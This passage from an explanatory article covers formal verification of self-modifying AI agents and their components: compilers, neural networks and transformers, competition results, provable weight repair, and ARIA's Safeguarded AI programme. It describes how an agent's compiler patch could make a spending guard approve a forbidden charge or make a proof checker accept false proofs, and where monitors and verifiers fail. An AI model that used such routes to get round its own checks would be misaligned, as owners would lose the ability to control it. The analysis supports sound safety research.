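Patches to the compiler are at least as dangerous because they can change a component without touching its source. Suppose the agent speeds up the compiler by storing all whole numbers in 32 bits. The spending guard's source and proof are unchanged, but the compiled guard now approves the 21-million-dollar charge from the earlier example. If the same compiler builds the checker, a patch could also make the checker accept false proofs, and reading the checker's code would not reveal the fault.

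Proofs about the compiler help here. Researchers who tested the C compiler CompCert in 2011 found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages but some in its unverified front end, according to kirancodes.me. Few compilers have such proofs, so an owner could keep a separate compiler, which the agent can't change, for the checker, the updater and the guard. The agent could then experiment with its own compiler for ordinary tools, but any resulting speed gains wouldn't extend to the critical components.

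## Neural networks: what can be proved and repaired, and at what size

An agent that can start a training run can patch its own model, for example by fine-tuning it on transcripts of successful tasks. A guard around the model, as in SEVerA, enforces its contract whatever the new weights are, but only on the outputs it checks. To show that the retrained model still behaves well everywhere else, the agent would need a proof about the weights. Researchers have such proofs for small networks and a few kinds of property, and the proofs get much harder as networks grow.

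### Why weights are harder to patch than code

A patch to the spending guard changes a few lines, and the rest of the harness depends only on the guard's interface. A neural network has no such interfaces. Fine-tuning usually shifts many weights slightly, and each weight affects the output for many unrelated inputs. Nobody can find the weights that make a model respect spending limits, retrain only those, and keep the old proof for the rest, so the verifier generally has to check the whole network again after a change.

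Most properties an owner wants also have no formal statement. For example, an owner may want the model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages. The model's input is a long sequence of numbers that represent pieces of text, so a specification would need a formula that picks out the sequences containing a hidden instruction and excludes, say, a security article that quotes one as a warning. If anyone could write that formula as code, the harness could use it to filter web pages, and the model would hardly need the ability to ignore hidden instructions.

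The properties researchers can state are mostly of two kinds. When a network's inputs are physical quantities, such as distances and speeds, an engineer can write down what the output should be for a whole range of inputs. For other networks, the property only compares outputs, for example by requiring that two nearly identical images get the same label.

### Collision-avoidance networks

The standard example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 small networks, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network receives five numbers about the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and recommends either a turn or "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can stay on course.

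Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and applies relu(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always recommends "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never recommends it if the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs don't alter the advice. Each proof covers infinitely many inputs, as a proof about the spending guard does. Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units.

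### How a verifier bounds the output

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

```
y = relu(x1 - x2) + relu(x2 - x1)      with  0 <= x1 <= 1  and  0 <= x2 <= 1
```

The owner wants a proof that *y* never exceeds 1. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The two differences always have opposite signs, so at least one unit outputs 0, and the true maximum is 1. The method can't account for this because it tracks each range separately.

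The verifier can recover it by splitting the problem into two cases:

1. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second unit outputs 0, so *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
2. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the first unit outputs 0, so *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1.

Each unit whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so *n* such units give up to 2ⁿ cases. Twenty units give up to about a million, and all 300 in an ACAS Xu network would give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

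A better bound can make splitting unnecessary. When *z* is between −1 and 1, relu(*z*) is never above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Putting this line in place of both units gives

```
y  <=  (x1 - x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 - x1 + 1)/2  =  1
```

The inputs cancel, so the proof needs no separate cases. But the line is loose in the middle, giving 0.5 at *z* = 0 although relu(0) is 0. In a deep network, such gaps carry over into later layers and grow. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" but says they work well in practice. The best current tools compute line-based bounds on graphics processors and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

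### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on 30 sets of networks and properties. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). For each network and property, a tool either proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

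The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Weights | Property | Proved | Counter­example found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays within safe limits from every safe starting state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
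| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Predictors for databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | Prediction errors stay within bounds; larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
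| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to chosen pixels don't change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster. The ACAS Xu questions originally took from seconds to days to settle, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network, but failed on more than a third of the questions about vision transformers with under 80,000 weights. Each VGG-16 property concerns only certain changes to the pixels of one photograph, so the proofs don't cover how the network labels any other photograph. The control-system proofs are about far smaller networks but cover every state in the permitted range, which is closer to what an owner needs from a critical subsystem.

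Even the largest of these networks, VGG-16, is small compared with language models. Qwen3-8B, the small language model that Banerjee and colleagues retrained inside SEVerA's guards, has nearly 60 times as many weights.

The sentence filters are probably the most relevant to agents. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then labels it, for example as asking whether the user is talking to a robot. The researchers generated many rephrasings of each sentence and found the smallest box containing the resulting points. For 418 of the 1,080 boxes, the tool proved that the network labels every point correctly. Ladner and colleagues suggest that such a network could screen the inputs to a larger system. An owner could let an agent retrain the filter and require a new proof each time. But the proof applies only to points inside the box, and the language model could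 turn a new rephrasing into a point outside it.

### Errors in the verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong, or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers, while α,β-CROWN had one, from a set of questions with counterexamples hidden to catch false proofs.

Other benchmark sets can't catch false proofs. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. That set excludes most questions with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would get full marks. ACT's score therefore can't show whether it has a better method or a bug. SobolBox got full marks on two other sets, although it estimates a network's range from samples and its proofs are, by its own description, "high-confidence but unsound".

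Rounding is another weakness, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. The two can disagree close to a limit, much as Dafny's unbounded integers differ from 32-bit ones. To allow for this, the 2026 competition rules award points for a counterexample that breaks the property only with the permitted output error of up to 0.0001, but they also accept another tool's proof of the same property.

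An updater could reduce these risks by requiring a proof that a second program can check. Researchers are working on verifiers that produce such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal. Meanwhile, the choice of tool matters a lot. Vibecheck, which took second place, was written in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.8. It gave no wrong answers on 3,373 test questions, but that doesn't prove the tool is sound.

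### What researchers have proved about transformers

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound because of attention, the step that determines how much each word influences the others. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input.

Suppose *q* and *k* each lie between 0 and 1, and the verifier needs a simple upper bound on their product *qk*. Both *q* and *k* will do. If *q* = 1 and *k* = 0.2, the product is 0.2, so *k* is exact and *q* is five times too large. If the values are swapped, *q* is the better choice. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that the best earlier method always picks the same one. They combine the two using the identity

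```
min(q, k) = q - relu(q - k)
```

The ReLU makes it possible to reuse existing techniques for ordinary networks. In 1,400 tests on ten small models that classify text as positive or negative, this approach gave tighter results than the earlier method in most cases but took longer. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention heads, the units that carry out attention, keep focusing on the same word when the numbers representing the input shift slightly. They used a larger model, GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. Earlier research had identified two heads in its first layer that respond to repeated names. For shifts of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify that one head kept its focus in all 60 test sentences, but they could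 certify this for the other head in only one sentence. The earlier research, which looked at single inputs, had missed this difference.

However, even a shift of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the certificates don't cover changing a single word of the text. The results for deeper layers and for the model's final output are weaker than proofs because they rely on an error estimate from sampled inputs. Zhang and colleagues multiply this estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They looked for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, but a sample can miss the worst case.

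The computation needed rises quickly with model size. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million weights, the method took about 45 minutes per input and certified 41.1% of cases. A search had found no counterexamples in 90.9% of cases, so many of the uncertified ones may well have been stable.

### Compact proofs

A robustness proof covers inputs close to one given input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves a lower bound on accuracy across all inputs, for a small transformer whose task is to output the largest of *K* numbers.

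One way to prove this is to run the model on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers and *K* = 4, there are 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs, which is few enough to run them all. For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens and prompts of 100 tokens, there would be about 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs, which is too many.

A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works. Suppose the transformer attends most to the largest number and then copies it. A proof could compare the attention the model gives to each pair of numbers, which takes only 64² (about 4,000) comparisons, and then check the copying step separately. This kind of proof takes less computation but usually guarantees a lower accuracy, because it has to assume the worst case for everything it doesn't calculate.

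Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more accurate accounts of how it works gave better guarantees. The strategies also worked on models trained from 151 different random starting points. This is encouraging for self-patching because an agent could rerun a strategy on its new weights after retraining. But if retraining changed how the model does the task, the proof would probably guarantee very little.

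The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call "structureless errors". A model's weights follow a simple pattern only roughly, with small irregular differences. These may mostly cancel out when the model runs, but a short proof can't cover each one individually, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. If the possible error doubled in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 would grow to more than 10.

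### Repairing weights with a proof

When a verifier finds a counterexample, the usual remedy is to train the network on it and hope that the network also improves on similar inputs. Provable repair instead searches for new weights that guarantee the property holds on chosen points or regions.

Suppose the two-unit network from before must never output more than 0.8. A repair may change the weights *a* and *b*, both of which are currently 1:

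```
y = a × relu(x1 - x2) + b × relu(x2 - x1)
```

The line *x*₁ = *x*₂ divides the square of possible inputs into two triangles. The output is linear within each triangle, so it is highest at a corner, and checking the four corners of the square is enough. The output is *a* at (1, 0), *b* at (0, 1), and 0 at the other two corners. The smallest repair sets both weights to 0.8, and the limit then holds at every point of the square.

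*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies this idea to larger networks. It divides a region into pieces on which the network is linear, and requires the property at the corners of each piece. The method is exact, meaning that the chosen layer has a repair for the whole region if and only if it has one for the corners. However, it works only for functions made of straight segments, such as ReLU, so it can't handle the softmax in a transformer's attention. The number of pieces can also grow exponentially.

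The guarantee covers only the property and region the owner chose. In the example, the output at (0.5, 0) was 0.5, already within the limit, but the repair reduced it to 0.4. If 0.5 was the right answer, the network is now wrong there. In a larger network, the same weights also affect inputs outside the repaired region, so the owner has to measure accuracy again on ordinary test data.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies provable repair to decisions about people, such as ensuring that two loan applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision. The method starts from a list of applicants and defines a neighbourhood of similar people around each one. It calculates the range of values that could reach the network's last layer from each neighbourhood, then looks for new last-layer weights that keep the output either never negative (approve) or always negative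 (refuse) across that range. Weights that do this for every neighbourhood make the network provably fair to everyone in those neighbourhoods. Such weights may not exist, and the guarantee doesn't cover people outside the neighbourhoods. Like the spending guard's specification, the theorem also permits refusing everyone.

Another approach is to train the whole network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained with recent methods of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary classifiers get over 95% right. When each colour value could change by up to 2 of its 255 steps, a network trained this way got 83.5% right, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for 66.0% of the images. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

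Some of the gap between accuracy and the proved share comes from the verifier's limits. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proved share fell to 60.3%. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of the images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. An agent that retrained a network only for accuracy could therefore make it harder to verify, and a check that required a proof would reject the patch even if the new network was better.

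None of these methods can yet show that a weight patch to a large language model is safe. The owner has to rely on tests and statistical checks, like those of the Statistical Gödel Machine, or keep the weights fixed and let the agent improve its harness.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Some researchers hope to get guarantees for far more capable systems by verifying the effects of their actions. The 2024 paper *Towards guaranteed safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system's actions meet the specification in the world model.

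This resembles the acceptance loop, with the world model as the main addition. A proof about an AI system that controls an electricity grid, unlike one about the spending guard, depends on how power flows, how demand changes and how often equipment fails.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann accepts that a direct proof about a neural network controlling a power grid may be infeasible. She suggests that an AI system could instead learn a certificate, which is hard to find but easier to check.

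Suppose a controller at least halves a drone's distance *x* from its course at every step. Then *V*(*x*) = *x*² falls to at most a quarter of its value each time, so the drone can't drift further away. The verifier has to check only one step from each possible position, not whole flights. The 2026 competition included 80 problems of this kind about a small four-rotor drone. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 68 of them and found counterexamples in the other 12.

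### Whether a world model can be trusted

In those drone proofs, the researchers modeled the drone with a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of flight. The guarantee holds only if this model is accurate, as with the Gödel machine's axioms about its environment. The network may imitate the equations imperfectly, and the equations may not accurately describe a real drone with a worn rotor flying in wind.

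No proof can close this gap completely, because whether a model matches the world is a question of evidence. The size of the gap also limits how much a proof is worth:

```
chance of harm  ≤  chance that the world model is wrong  +  chance of harm that the proof allows
```

If the proof limits the risk to one in a million but there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, the owner can conclude only that the risk is at most about 5%. A stricter proof would hardly change that figure.

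The first of two replies in Ammann's plan is to build uncertainty into the model, including uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. The drone's model could allow any wind up to 15 metres per second, and the proof would have to hold for every wind in that range. This helps with known unknowns, but the range has to be limited, because no controller could satisfy the property in every possible wind.

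The second reply is to keep checking the model while the system runs. A monitor compares sensor readings with what the model permits, and a simpler backup controller can take over if they don't match. This should work well when a mismatch shows up before any harm and the system can reach a safe state, for example by landing the drone. It helps less if the first sign of a mistake is the accident itself, or if the backup relies on the same faulty assumption.

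### Harms that are hard to specify

Engineers can formally specify that a power grid's frequency must stay between two limits, but it is much harder to specify that a chatbot must not manipulate a lonely user. The specification would have to define manipulation, and the world model would have to predict how the user reacts to each sentence. Many of the harms people fear from advanced AI, such as large-scale deception or a gradual loss of human control over institutions, are more like the chatbot case.

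Ammann suggests that a specification could limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. A grid controller would then not be blamed for a power cut that a storm would have caused anyway, but someone still has to define the harmful outcome. Her plan also funds research on how affected people can agree on acceptable risks. That research could settle who decides and may produce better specifications, but people can agree that manipulation is bad without having a formal definition of it.

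A more modest reply is to use the method only where people can write the specification. The programme's intended applications, such as grid management, supply chains and medical devices, fit this description. The case for the proposal is fairly strong there because engineers already have tested models and written safety limits. It is weak for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, and restricting AI to well-specified tasks would sacrifice much of what makes such assistants useful.

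### ARIA's change of course

The larger aim of the original Safeguarded AI plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that provides such guarantees. Ammann gives two reasons for changing the plan. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled its plan to fine-tune models for this work and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

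ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced the first change in November 2025, explaining that general models had improved so quickly that better tools for them would achieve more than specialised models. Dalrymple, who launched the programme, has since become its technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its work on tools was fully funded by May 2026, and ARIA expects its open call for applications to fund only a few more projects.

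Neither reason implies that world models or specifications are unworkable. But the programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where the objections to both are weakest. Source code already describes a program's behaviour almost completely, and a requirement such as "no request can read another user's memory" is easy to state. Ammann's main precedent also involves code. In an earlier US defence programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.
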